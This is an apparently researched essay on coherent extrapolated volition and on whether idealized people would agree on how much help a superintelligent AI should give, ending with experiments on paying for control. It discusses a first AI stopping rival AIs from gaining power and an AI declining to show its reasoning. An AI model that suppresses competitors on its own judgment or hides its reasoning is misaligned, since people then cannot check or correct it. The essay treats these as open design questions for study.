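# Self-reliance and help from a superintelligent AI: would people agree on reflection, or must each choose?

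## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligent AI would be far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task, and it could take over most of what people now do for themselves. Suppose a benevolent one makes the same offer to two neighbours: it will cure their illnesses, do their work and see that they never go short of anything. Marta accepts. She has worked night shifts for twenty years and nursed her father through the last three, and she cannot think of anything worth having that the hardship gave her. Daniel would rather not. He wants to build his own house and feed his family from his own land, and he suspects the farm would become a hobby if a machine were standing by to do it all better.

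Some proposals would have a superintelligent AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, not just on what they ask for today. This doesn't settle how much help the AI should give. People idealized in this way might agree, or they might stay divided, with some wanting everything provided and others wanting self-reliance, which means having what happens to you depend on your own choices and efforts.

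### What a person decides and what a person wants

These proposals start from a distinction between a person's decision and their volition. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which he wrote at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is for box B, because in a plain sense that is the box he wants.

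Yudkowsky describes in four ways what is wrong with handing Fred the box he asked for. Fred would be disappointed, and happier with the other box. He would later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along. And if he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. All four are reasons to give Fred box B, but the same considerations can conflict when the choice is about help from an AI. Daniel might be happier, year by year, if the AI did everything, and might never regret it, yet he might still choose the farm if he knew all this in advance. An AI that went by his happiness would then treat him differently from one that went by his informed choice. Yudkowsky's proposal, as he later defined it, relies mostly on informed choice.

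Fred's case also matters for self-reliance. Yudkowsky says a helpful friend who knows where the diamond is might advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, burn box A, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his own mistake so that he takes more care next time. These options leave different amounts of the work to Fred, so a helper can know for certain that Fred wants the diamond and still not know whether he wants someone to give it to him.

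The diamond is an easy case because the imagined Fred differs from the real one only in knowing where it is. For harder questions, we have to specify what the imagined, better-placed Fred is like. Yudkowsky specifies four conditions, and a person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if all four held.

One condition is that the person *knew more*, as in the diamond example. Marta does not know what her tenth year without work would feel like, and Daniel does not know how often families on small farms lose a child to an illness a machine could have cured. Learning either fact might change someone's mind.

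One condition is that the person *thought faster*, which Yudkowsky extends to include thinking better. In his example, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week to think would see and prefer a much simpler way. More thought might also change what Daniel prefers. He already relies on vaccines and a tractor, so he has to explain why those leave him self-reliant and the AI would not, and perhaps he can.

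Another condition is that the person *were more the person they wished they were*. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he is protecting others, but he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition because the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it. It isn't obvious whether this condition favors accepting more help or less. Daniel may refuse help out of a pride he would disown, while Marta may accept everything and wish she were the sort of person who didn't.

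Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they *had grown up farther together*. People change one another's minds, so he does not want to know what someone would conclude after years alone in a padded cell. An extrapolation that ignored this influence would not describe real people. The condition matters a great deal for self-reliance, because how ashamed a person feels to take help surely depends in part on what the neighbours think of people who take it.

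A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists three directions in which to extrapolate a single person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge together with some added self-control. It cautions that adding self-control requires someone to say which parts of a person ought to govern the others. Marta and Daniel would recognize this problem, because part of Daniel wants to lie in bed and part of him wants to get up and milk the cows.

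This gives a helper dangerous latitude, because anyone can claim to know what another person would want on reflection. Yudkowsky warned against acting on such claims among human beings. He wrote that a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the other person would readily agree, because people guess badly and are too fond of running other people's lives in the name of helping them. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence called for different precautions, since it could kill someone by carrying out their wish to the letter.

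### Three arrangements

Marta and Daniel could live under any of three arrangements.

Under full provision, the AI supplies whatever people need or want. Marta gets what she asked for. Daniel can refuse each thing it offers, but he knows the AI will feed him if the harvest fails. *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story that Yudkowsky cites, is a well-known nightmare version of this arrangement. Its robots protect human life and prevent pain and distress but care nothing for liberty. Full provision need not turn out that way, because people also want liberty and a benevolent AI would have to take that into account. Yudkowsky twice lists self-reliance itself among the things people treasure, along with love, laughter and fairness.

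Global restraint means that the AI limits its help in the same way for everyone. It might stop plagues and wars but leave people to earn a living. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want something like this, with the AI giving civilization "emergency first aid" and leaving humanity to do its own work. Daniel keeps a world in which effort counts, but Marta goes back to the night shift, partly because other people value effort.

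Opt-in assistance gives help only to the individuals or communities that choose it, at the level they choose. Marta signs up for everything, and Daniel signs up only for antibiotics. This may be the right answer for the two of them, but it works less well for people whose wishes concern more than their own lives.

### Wishes about one's own life and wishes about other people's

The terms for this difficulty come from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished personal from external preferences in an essay on law school admissions in The New York Review of Books in February 1976. The essay became part of his book *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). A personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of some good or opportunity, while an external preference is about the assignment of goods and opportunities to others. BLTC Research's dictionary entry *Preference* describes this as the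 difference between what I do or get and what other people do or get.

Dworkin used the distinction to make an argument about fairness. Suppose a town can afford a swimming pool or a theatre, and its officials want to satisfy as many preferences as they can. Some residents who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes or think the theatre immoral. If the officials count those preferences too, they add the weight of other people's approval to the swimmers' own wishes, which Dworkin called double counting. Theatregoers would then lose partly because other people think little of how they live, and not only because more people want to swim.

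The same thing can happen with help from an AI. Suppose the ten people in a village must all live under one arrangement for medicine. Four want the AI to treat them, and three want to do without it in their own lives. The other three are about to move away and have no stake in the choice, but they think a machine shouldn't rescue anyone. The AI's medicine loses six to four if every preference counts, but wins four to three if only personal preferences count. If the village instead lets each person choose, all seven personal preferences are satisfied and the three external ones are not.

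"I want to earn my own living" is a personal preference, and someone who holds it can satisfy it by opting out. "Nobody should be rescued by a machine" is an external preference, which opting out can't satisfy as long as Marta opts in. People who welcome help can have external preferences too. Marta may accept Daniel refusing medicine for himself but object to him refusing it for his six-year-old, and most people would probably agree with her.

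Some wishes concern both a person's own life and other people's. Dworkin's example is a white student's preference for white classmates. It concerns the student's own company but usually draws on contempt for others, and Dworkin thought no practical test could separate the two elements. A wish for self-reliance can also involve other people, without any contempt for them. Daniel may want to live among people who need one another, where neighbours help raise a barn because otherwise there would be no barn. This is a wish about his own life, but it requires his neighbours to go without the machine that builds barns overnight, so he can satisfy it only if a community opts out with him.

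Answering letters in The New York Review of Books that July, Dworkin said that nobody could be a liberal without holding some external preferences. He objected only to treating their popularity as a justification. He argued that a welfare programme is justified if it serves people's personal preferences or if fairness demands it, and that majority approval makes it no more or less justified. By Dworkin's reasoning, someone who believes that machines should rescue nobody is free to argue that this is true, but cannot justify the view by counting how many people hold it.

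Yudkowsky's proposal has no such filter. It starts from whatever people care about, including how others should live, so if enough extrapolated people wanted strongly enough to limit what everyone receives, that wish could prevail. A questioner objected that a minority's idea of its rights should at least apply to its own members. Yudkowsky answered that building this in from the start would mean choosing libertarianism on humanity's behalf, and that he was not sure enough of libertarianism to do that. Whether to include such a protection could matter a great deal. A reader commenting on Arbital argues that people who just want to live happy, normal lives can probably all have what they want once there is enough to go round, but that many people also have preferences about what happens in the world, and those compete.

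### Agreeing on a level and agreeing on a rule

People could agree about help from a superintelligent AI in two ways, which discussions of the subject easily confuse. They might agree on how much help to accept, for example that the AI should cure diseases but leave work to people. Or they might agree on a rule for settling disagreements about how much, such as letting each person choose or following the majority. Marta and Daniel could disagree about how much help to accept for the rest of their lives and still agree that each should decide for their own household.

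Arbital gives an example of how people can agree on a method while disagreeing about the answer. One scientist thinks the mass of the electron is about 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and another thinks it is about 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and neither would be satisfied with a compromise at 9.1 × 10⁻³¹. But both might happily program the AI to weigh the evidence by the rules of probability and report what it finds. Arbital notes that they would agree to this more easily while the answer is still unknown. The parallel with help is imperfect because a good method can find the electron's mass, but there may be no single right amount of help for everyone. Arbital concedes something close to this when it says that different people probably do not all have the same moral question in mind.

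Another of Arbital's examples is closer to this question. On reflection, almost everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips (the stock example of what an AI with a badly chosen goal might do to them), but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. An AI that acted on their shared wishes should prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings alone. If people care only about how much help they get themselves, the level of help is like the toppings, and nearly everyone could accept the rule "let each choose". That comparison fails if many people have lasting external preferences, which are about how much help others get. The villager who thinks a machine should rescue nobody will reject the rule as well as the level, because the rule gives Marta exactly what he objects to. Agreement on a rule therefore depends more on how much people mind what their neighbours do than on how much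 they disagree about their own lives.

Evidence that people agree on how much help to take from the AI is poor evidence that they agree on letting each person choose, and the reverse is also true. If 90% of people wanted the AI to do their work for them, we would still know little about whether they would let the other 10% refuse. And people who all valued the freedom to choose might choose very different amounts of help.

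No one can run the extrapolation to find out. Yudkowsky described what the procedure should approximate but left the method as "something complicated". Arbital describes the whole scheme as far too hard to be the goal of a first advanced AI, partly because even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and has values built into it. The closest method available now is to ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, consider this method as a way to keep AI systems accurate. They call it a real but partial improvement on ordinary feedback, because it works only if people's existing beliefs do not distort the exercise. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes AI that supports human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

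The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from what people choose when offered help today, from how their disagreements change when they learn more and talk, and from communities that have already turned down technology or public aid. Each of these partly meets one or two of Yudkowsky's conditions. Someone who has lived with an offer of help for twenty years knows more about it than someone who first met it in a questionnaire, and neighbours who have argued the matter out have grown up a little farther together. But a survey answer is still a decision in Yudkowsky's sense, and the person giving it may be mistaken about what would get them what they want. If people divide over help today, that is some reason to expect their volitions to divide too. The reason is stronger if they disagree about what they want their lives to be like than if they disagree about facts, which more knowledge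 could settle.

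## The 2004 proposal: what the AI does when wishes about help conflict

If an AI has worked out what Marta, Daniel and everyone else would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and they still disagree about help, it needs a way to turn billions of conflicting wishes into a decision. Yudkowsky called his proposal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) because the AI would act on the wishes that cohere, meaning roughly that many people share them strongly and few strongly oppose them. He described the details as ad hoc, expected to replace them, and demoted some before he had finished the paper. They are still worth going through because the AI's decision depends heavily on how it counts objections.

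### Spread, muddle and distance

Before the AI weighs anyone's wish about help, it has to judge how clear the wish is, using three factors Yudkowsky lists.

Spread is unpredictability in what someone's extrapolated volition would be. In the proposal's example, a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random or impossible to compute. Daniel might welcome a machine doctor if his first child fell ill and refuse one if his children stayed healthy, and the AI may be unable to tell which will happen. Asking what kind of person he wishes he were could reduce the spread or increase it. If he hasn't decided whether he wants to be proud or easygoing, hundreds of his later choices about help are uncertain too.

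Muddle is self-contradiction. A muddled person would not want the banana if they got it, but would complain indignantly if they didn't. Marta could be muddled about housework, feeling useless if the AI does all of it but complaining if it leaves her the washing-up.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to the person they are now. At a short distance, they would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would need a long education and a lot of argument before the volition seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Suppose Marta would get bored after a year of leisure and want a part-time job. She could probably accept that today, so the distance is short. If in a thousand years she would treasure hauling water by hand, for reasons she couldn't understand today, the distance is long.

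Spread is easy to confuse with disagreement. If Marta would certainly accept all help and Daniel would certainly refuse all of it, neither has any spread, but they disagree completely. Under the proposal, the AI weighs people's opposing wishes, but when humanity's future course is unpredictable because people have not yet made up their minds, it should leave options open and wait for them to decide.

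The AI may have to do a lot to leave people's options open. It might have to treat a man's appendicitis at thirty so that he is alive to make decisions at forty. Too much help could also close options. If machines grow all the food for three generations, there may be nobody left to teach Daniel's grandchildren how to farm. An AI that was serious about waiting would probably provide some medicine and make sure that some people still knew how to farm.

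### Weighing a yes against a no

Coherence increases when more people actively agree on a wish, and when they hold it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases when more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. This differs from a majority vote, and Yudkowsky says a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

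Suppose 60% of extrapolated people mildly want the AI to take over everyone's work, although many of them would soon complain about having nothing to do. Another 10% strongly and consistently want to go on earning a living, and the remaining 30% don't care. A vote would go six to one for the AI doing the work, but under the weighing rules the 10% might stop it. Whether they would is uncertain because there is no formula for weighing the strength of a wish against the number of people who share it.

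If the AI would otherwise do everyone's work whether they liked it or not, it seems good that the 10% can block it, because Daniel would lose his way of life for something that other people only half want. It seems much worse if the 10% block an offer that Marta could accept and Daniel could turn down. Their wish to earn their own living gives them no reason to block that offer, so they would need a strong external preference about how Marta lives, which the rules would count like any other.

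The AI's weighing of wishes also favours "no", because Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it. The AI needs less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. Futures in which a plague kills everyone are a narrow range, and the AI can rule them out while leaving people free to do almost anything else. Futures in which nobody ever has to work are also a narrow range, and the AI would need much wider agreement to steer towards them.

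Rewording a request doesn't change how much agreement it needs. "Give everyone food" sounds like steering and "prevent hunger" sounds like ruling something out, but the agreement needed depends on how many futures remain. Guaranteeing that nobody, anywhere, ever goes short of anything rules out most of the futures people might otherwise have had, so it needs wide agreement. However, no one knows how to measure a range of futures, and a lot of help, such as a cure for cancer, would leave a range that is neither very wide nor very narrow.

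In the proposal, the wishes of our future selves carry less weight the more distant those selves are from us, and a wish to make something happen loses weight faster than a wish to prevent something. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

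The same rule treats Marta and Daniel unequally, because it protects people from help they don't want better than it protects them from being refused help they do want. If Daniel's distant future self loves luxury for reasons he can't grasp, that self has little power to force luxury on him. If Marta's distant future self reveres hard work, it can't easily send her back to the night shift either. But it could object that she will regret the comforts she is asking for, and the AI is supposed to listen carefully to objections. Marta could then lose help she wants because of a regret that nobody can explain to her.

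Yudkowsky then demoted these rules in the same paper. He realized that he had confused designing a world that would be nice to live in with designing an initial dynamic, the first procedure the AI runs to find out what people want. Weighing and compromise might suit the first purpose, but they could do damage in the second, because a requirement to compromise is very hard to remove if removing it also takes a compromise. Suppose 85% of people strongly want to replace the whole system with one in which each household chooses its own level of help, and 15% strongly object. If every change requires a compromise, the objectors can force a half-measure each time.

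So he wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. He reclassified the weighing rules as "auxiliary dynamics", features that people might choose for a world they would live in, and would keep them in the initial dynamic only if they did not make it too hard to change. He left both versions in the paper to show he was still working on the problem, and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

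Daniel's 10% are therefore less secure than they first appeared. They might block an ordinary measure, but a large enough majority could change the rules that let them block it. Arbital's later account again gives a strong minority a central role. It argues that a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be decisive, because it doesn't seem that most people would gain much from hurting them once there is a superintelligence. This example is reassuring partly because the majority gives up so little. If Daniel's group blocked medicine for everyone, Marta would give up a great deal, and she might want the medicine as strongly as the group wants her not to have it.

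### How the AI could limit itself or stop

The initial dynamic doesn't have to stay in charge. Yudkowsky wanted to be able to ask it, in effect, to write whatever code humanity would want to run. The result could be another AI, a legislature or a constitution. If people's extrapolated volitions were against having a machine act on those volitions, the AI would replace itself with something they did want, or shut down in an orderly way. He saw no need for a special clause about this, since an AI that does what people want will stop if they want it to. If everyone agreed with Daniel on reflection, the AI could shut down even though no one had programmed it to value self-reliance.

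The AI might also stop because there was too much spread and muddle to get an answer. It was not allowed to guess, and had to leave the question pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent. The programmers could then try another reasonable definition of "want", but only a few times, and they could not force people's volitions to agree. They could also refuse to start the AI, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, but they could not choose the outcome themselves.

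He guessed that the AI would keep running but do only a limited amount, and that people would want it to "satisfice", or settle for a good enough result instead of looking for the best one. An AI that satisficed might cure Marta's illness and leave the rest to her, whereas one that tried to make her life as good as possible would get involved even in what she ate for breakfast. This is what he meant by applying "emergency first aid" to civilization without doing humanity's work on its behalf.

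First aid is also easier to authorize. Yudkowsky guessed that the more obvious a need is, the more likely people's volitions are to converge on meeting it, and the AI could detect this without knowing much about any particular person. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people agree on some proposition. That could be enough to justify stopping a plague, but not to decide how much help to give Marta, because the AI still wouldn't know whether she was one of the people who agreed.

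Yudkowsky extended the restraint to advice. He guessed that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. If they got into the habit of consulting their extrapolated volitions, the AI would eventually find that they knew no way to answer a question except to ask the AI. Daniel would probably approve, but he might also want to know why the AI had cured his neighbour's cattle and not his, since people can't easily check a helper that never explains itself.

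This is all a prediction about what people would ask for, not a limit on what the AI may do. If people on reflection wanted full provision, the procedure would allow it. Yudkowsky had a low opinion of such predictions. He announced that members of his mailing list would have to donate money before they could argue about what CEV would produce, starting at $10 for 48 hours.

### Whether first aid is an alien gift

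Samantha Atkins, one of the readers whose questions he answered, thought that even a benevolent AI of this kind, whatever he called it, would be a solution from outside humanity, an alien "gift" to fix what human beings could not. Atkins asked why humanity should not instead improve itself until it could take care of its own problems.

Yudkowsky replied that the arrangement would not last forever and was meant to give humanity a breathing space in which to grow up. He also denied that the help would come from outside. The programmers and their donors were human and intended to fix these problems, so he saw this as humanity solving its own problems, at least on a very abstract level.

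The point about the donors does little to address Daniel's concern. He wanted an achievement of his own. If a machine puts up his barn overnight, he hasn't built it, and it makes little difference that another human built the machine, because that achievement belongs to the species. The point might satisfy someone who cares only that humanity should look after itself, which is partly what Atkins's objection is about.

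The breathing space is a better answer, but it depends on two further claims. The first is that there is an emergency. Yudkowsky thought that someone would otherwise build an AI that wiped out humanity, leaving people no time to improve themselves first. The second is that people would grow up while the AI protected them. He expected that as they became wiser, their decisions would come to match their volitions, and their direct votes could then replace the AI's extrapolation. He may be right, but Atkins could reasonably worry that people learn to handle serious problems by facing them.

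In Arbital's later version, CEV is too difficult a goal for a first attempt, so the first advanced AI should probably be a "Task AGI", which carries out some limited task. People would use it to escape the immediate danger and then try CEV, as they had agreed in advance. This weakens the argument from emergency. If a simpler AI has already got people out of immediate danger, those who want to run the second one need another reason, and Daniel can ask why people shouldn't handle the rest themselves.

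### Starting from everyone or from each person

Yudkowsky thought it would make sense for the AI to end up giving each person what their own extrapolated volition asks for, without weighing it against other people's, but that it could not start that way. Under this arrangement, Daniel would get his farm and Marta her rest, and no majority could overrule either of them. He called the move from collective to individual a "one-way hatch". A procedure that considers everyone's wishes together can hand decisions over to individuals if people turn out to want that, but he argued that a procedure that only follows each individual's wishes has no way to redesign the rules for how those individuals affect one another. If the programmers got those rules wrong, people would be stuck with the mistake.

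Somebody has to decide, for instance, who counts as an individual. Programmers who start with today's human beings can let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Babies are a harder case, because a six-month-old has no plan to become an adult human being and is set on that course by its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might turn it into something its parents would not recognize. Yudkowsky admitted that a later civilization might see nothing wrong with this, but he didn't want the design of the first procedure to settle the matter.

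Yudkowsky said there was a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Christian Rovner, another of his questioners, was uncomfortable with what a collective procedure could do and asked for minorities to keep their rights over themselves. He objected that libertarianism could hardly be an imposition, since it means not imposing your will on others. Yudkowsky told him to take one more step and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

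In the full reply, Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, even taking his argument for caution into account. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest nonconsensual touch, but he was no longer sure. He guessed that people would give the AI's successor a bill of rights, perhaps a permanent one, but he expected that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He also said that if people could go from individual to collective but not back, he would advocate starting with individuals.

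So the argument depends heavily on whether free individuals are unable to reach a collective arrangement. In one sense they can, by signing contracts. Suppose everyone has an AI that follows only their own extrapolated wishes. Daniel and forty neighbours want to live without machine harvests, but each knows he would give in during a bad year. They could all have their AIs hold them to a common rule for twenty years. In principle, everyone on Earth could sign an agreement like this, including one to follow the majority from then on.

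Contracts can't bind people who refuse to sign, so one holdout keeps an agreement from being universal. They also can't bind people who are unable to sign, such as babies, people with advanced dementia and people who haven't been born. Contracts also need rules about who can make one, how long it can last and what happens to someone who breaks it. People can't settle all of these rules by contract, because they need some of them before they can make the first one. So Yudkowsky is right that starting with individuals involves some collective decisions, which the programmers would be making for everyone.

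The move in the other direction is not guaranteed either, because a collective procedure can free individuals only if the collective wants it to. An 80% majority that has just disenfranchised the other 20% may not want that.

On the narrower question of help, the programmers could take a middle course by building in one right and leaving everything else open. Under this right, the AI would not help a person whose own extrapolated volition refuses the help. Anyone could waive the right, so if including it turned out to be a mistake, nearly everyone could correct the mistake for themselves. The exception would be Daniel, because nobody could rescue him against his own considered wishes. Most of the harm would fall on him, but his untreated infection could spread to Marta, and he has a six-year-old. Yudkowsky could reply that he doesn't trust a programmer to get such details right, but that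 seems like a better reason to define the right narrowly than to leave it out.

### Waiting until everyone agrees

Another way to prevent a majority from overruling anyone is to require unanimity. In a 2012 online debate about CEV, one participant favoured an AI that would remove existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its whole future) and do nothing else until everybody's extrapolated volition agreed to it. The participant reasoned that people who would never trust each other's AIs could all support this one, because they would approve of anything else it did.

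The reply was that such an AI would do too little to be worth building. Removing existential risks, read narrowly, doesn't include stopping half of humanity from murdering the other half, and the AI would not intervene because the murderers would not agree to it. The defender answered that people who knew more and had enough to live on would not want to kill for extra resources. If some still did, he would rather leave the matter to humans than have an AI enforce one side's values. He added that people could talk to each other or build a second AI.

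The second AI is a problem, though, because the first can only protect humanity from dangerous AIs if it can stop any other AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten it. If Marta and her friends build a powerful AI to provide for them, the first AI must either tolerate something that could one day override it or step in. Stepping in would go beyond declining to help Marta, because it would stop her from getting help elsewhere.

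Strict unanimity might not even authorize the AI to prevent human extinction, the one job it is permitted to do. Some people want the world to end. Many of them have religious reasons that more knowledge might change, but a few may think the universe would be better without us. If one such wish survived extrapolation, there would be no unanimity, and the AI would be preventing extinction only because the programmers had made an exception. That exception is very sensible, but the programmers would then need a reason not to make another one for cancer.

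An AI that holds back because people disagree is also different from one that holds back because people want it to, even if the two behave the same way for a while. Suppose two villages of ten people each have a disease the AI could cure. In the first, all ten have thought it over and want to find the cure themselves. In the second, nine want the AI to cure them and one doesn't want it to cure anybody. Under a unanimity rule, the AI does nothing in either village. In the first it is respecting a shared wish for self-reliance, but in the second it leaves nine people ill because one person objects, and it would start work as soon as he changed his mind. Its inaction in the second village therefore doesn't show that people, on reflection, want a restrained AI.

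People who want the AI to show restraint can also choose what kind. They might ask it to stop epidemics but leave poverty to them. If the AI holds back only because people disagree, its limits depend on where they happen to disagree, and these could be limits that nobody would have chosen.

The unanimity rule also favours whoever likes the default. If the AI does nothing until everyone agrees, Daniel needs nobody's permission to live without its help, while Marta needs permission from everyone on Earth to receive it. If the AI provided everything until everyone agreed that it should stop, their positions would be reversed. Doing nothing is therefore not a neutral default. Making help available to anyone who asks isn't neutral either, because it disappoints people with external preferences, but it would at least let Marta and Daniel each have most of what they want for their own lives.

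Requiring a large majority instead of unanimity makes the problem less severe but creates others. If the threshold is too high, a small minority who believe that death is good for people could prevent the AI from curing ageing. If it is too low, 99% of people could agree to harm the other 1%. The AI can't find out what threshold people would want without already using one, so the programmers have to choose the first threshold.

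Arbital gives an example of how much damage a badly chosen starting point can do. In some bargaining schemes, people negotiate from what would happen if they reached no deal. In one version, the AI would then pick a random person as dictator. Suppose that 99% of people would create a heaven worth +1 to everyone else, and 1% would create a hell worth −100. The expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 99% would therefore do better to give the 1% all the resources in return for a promise not to create hell. Thomas Cederborg pointed out this flaw, and in a note added in 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that it was more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator. Daniel would not create a hell, but he too gets bargaining power from a default that hurts Marta more than it hurts him. If her only alternative to a deal is no medicine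 at all, she may agree to very little medicine.

Arbital doesn't require unanimity, and it gives disagreement less weight as a reason for leaving people without help. The AI should ignore matters on which wishes fail to cohere but still look for something useful to do. If two people want juice and you can bring only one kind, you should bring one that both like. If there isn't one, you bring a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. If someone's tastes in pizza are hopelessly inconsistent, you can let them pick the toppings and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. On this view, the AI shouldn't let anyone starve just because people disagree about full provision.

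The later account also adds a check on the result. The AI would extrapolate the volitions of the people who contributed to building it, and these extrapolated contributors could accept or reject the outcome for everyone but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would act without any concern for others. If they rejected that version too, the AI would shut down safely.

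This is meant to deal with people who would happily enslave others, and it might work on them. It would do much less about the villager who thinks a machine should rescue nobody, because he may care a great deal about Marta and believe she would be a better and happier person if she had to manage on her own.

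## What people choose now when help is on offer

Nobody has yet been offered help from a superintelligence, but researchers have offered people smaller kinds of help and recorded who takes it. They have measured how much money people will give up to keep an outcome in their own hands, which parts of their jobs they would give to an AI, and how they rate an AI that has taken over much of their lives. People differ a lot in what they choose. How much we can learn from this depends on why they differ, because people who refuse help because they overrate themselves are in a different position from those who refuse knowing what they will lose.

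### Paying to keep control

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) tried to tell these two people apart. Their 2012 working paper of the same title describes the experiment in detail. The participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, each had to answer ten logic and reasoning questions, and an anonymous partner had to answer a different set. Before the quiz, each participant made a series of bets, choosing each time whether to win $20 if she got a particular question right or if her partner got one of his right.

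Someone who keeps betting on herself might just think she is cleverer than her partner. So before mentioning the bets, the economists showed her every question from both quizzes for 15 seconds and asked how likely she was to answer hers correctly and how likely he was to answer his. To encourage honest estimates, they had the computer pick a question at random and draw a random chance of winning. If her estimate was higher than the draw, her $20 depended on whether the answer was correct. Otherwise, she got a lottery ticket with the drawn chance of winning. Exaggerating her own chance of being right could only make her miss out on a ticket with better odds.

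When she came to bet, she saw only her two estimates, not the questions. Suppose she had said 55% for herself and 60% for her partner. Each bet pays $20 or nothing, so a bet on herself is worth $11 on average and a bet on her partner $12. If she still bets on herself, she is giving up an average of $1, by her own estimates, to have the money depend on her. Overconfidence can't explain this choice, because any overconfidence is already in the 55%. Her attitude to risk doesn't explain it either, because both bets have the same two possible payoffs.

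Owens and colleagues found that participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, whereas people with the same beliefs who cared only about money would have done so 56.4% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to bet on themselves. This is a fairly pure test of self-reliance, because participants take the same quiz whichever way they bet. The bet only changes whether their winnings depend on their own effort.

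Participants varied a lot around these averages. According to the working paper, over 80% followed a simple rule, betting on themselves as long as this cost no more than some fixed amount. The most common amount was zero. More than a quarter of participants would pay something for control, and a few would pay to avoid it. The average amount was between $0.62 and $1.19, but a minority can produce an average like that. If three people in ten would give up $3 and the other seven nothing, the average is 90 cents.

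The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In the working paper, participants bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, whereas people with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have done so 50% of the time. Owens and colleagues attributed about two thirds of that gap to overconfidence and the rest to the wish for control. The wish for control therefore accounted for a little over 3 percentage points, compared with 8.5 in the published article.

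People may also back themselves because they know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's and prefer the gamble they understand. To check this, the economists told some participants more about the partner, including how confident he was, how he had done on an earlier quiz and how often other people had answered the question correctly. They found little sign that this reduced the premium. They also suspected that showing people their own estimates made them reluctant to give up money so openly. Another 22 participants, who bet without estimating any chances, backed themselves significantly more often. That fits the suspicion, but since they gave no estimates, some of the difference could be due to overconfidence.

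Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied the wish to make the decision oneself, rather than the wish to have one's own performance count, which the quiz had tested. In their experiment, a "principal" either decides how a joint project will go or leaves the decision to an "agent". Whoever decides also chooses how much effort to put in, and effort costs money but makes success more likely. The principal has to state the minimum effort he would require from the agent before handing over the decision. At exactly that level, he should be indifferent between deciding and delegating.

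Each option amounts to a lottery, with a known chance of one payment and otherwise another. The economists later offered the principal the same two lotteries with no decision attached and measured what certain sum each was worth to him. Suppose he values the lottery from deciding at $10 and the one from delegating at $12. He was indifferent between deciding and delegating, so control must have been worth $2 to him. Overconfidence can't explain the gap, because the effort levels fix the chances of success and nobody has to guess how good he is. Expected earnings and dislike of risk can't explain it either, because his valuations of the lotteries already include both.

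Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued the decision for its own sake. In the quiz, the most common price for control was zero, but the two experiments measure different things. In Bartling's experiment, the principal's decision also affects the agent's pay, so he may partly be paying for power over someone else. Daniel can be self-reliant without having power over anyone. *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis based on another experiment, reports that people who value decision rights more also tend to have a stronger preference for self-determination, while aversion to paternalism is not a significant motive. That is some reason to think people want to run their own affairs and don't just resent others claiming to know better.

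In the quiz, the partner was another student, so keeping control cost participants little. It would cost much more with a far more capable helper. If an AI had a 99% chance of answering correctly and a participant had a 55% chance, betting on herself would cost her $8.80 on average, and anyone willing to give up only around a dollar to keep control would let the AI answer. We can't safely infer from this that Daniel would give up his farm, because giving up a quiz question wouldn't change how he lives.

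Whether people accept help also depends on how much it leaves for them to do. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people are unwilling to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they can slightly change the result. If the same is true of larger kinds of help, some people who seem to want none might accept nearly all of it, as long as they still had a part to play.

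### Which tasks workers would hand over

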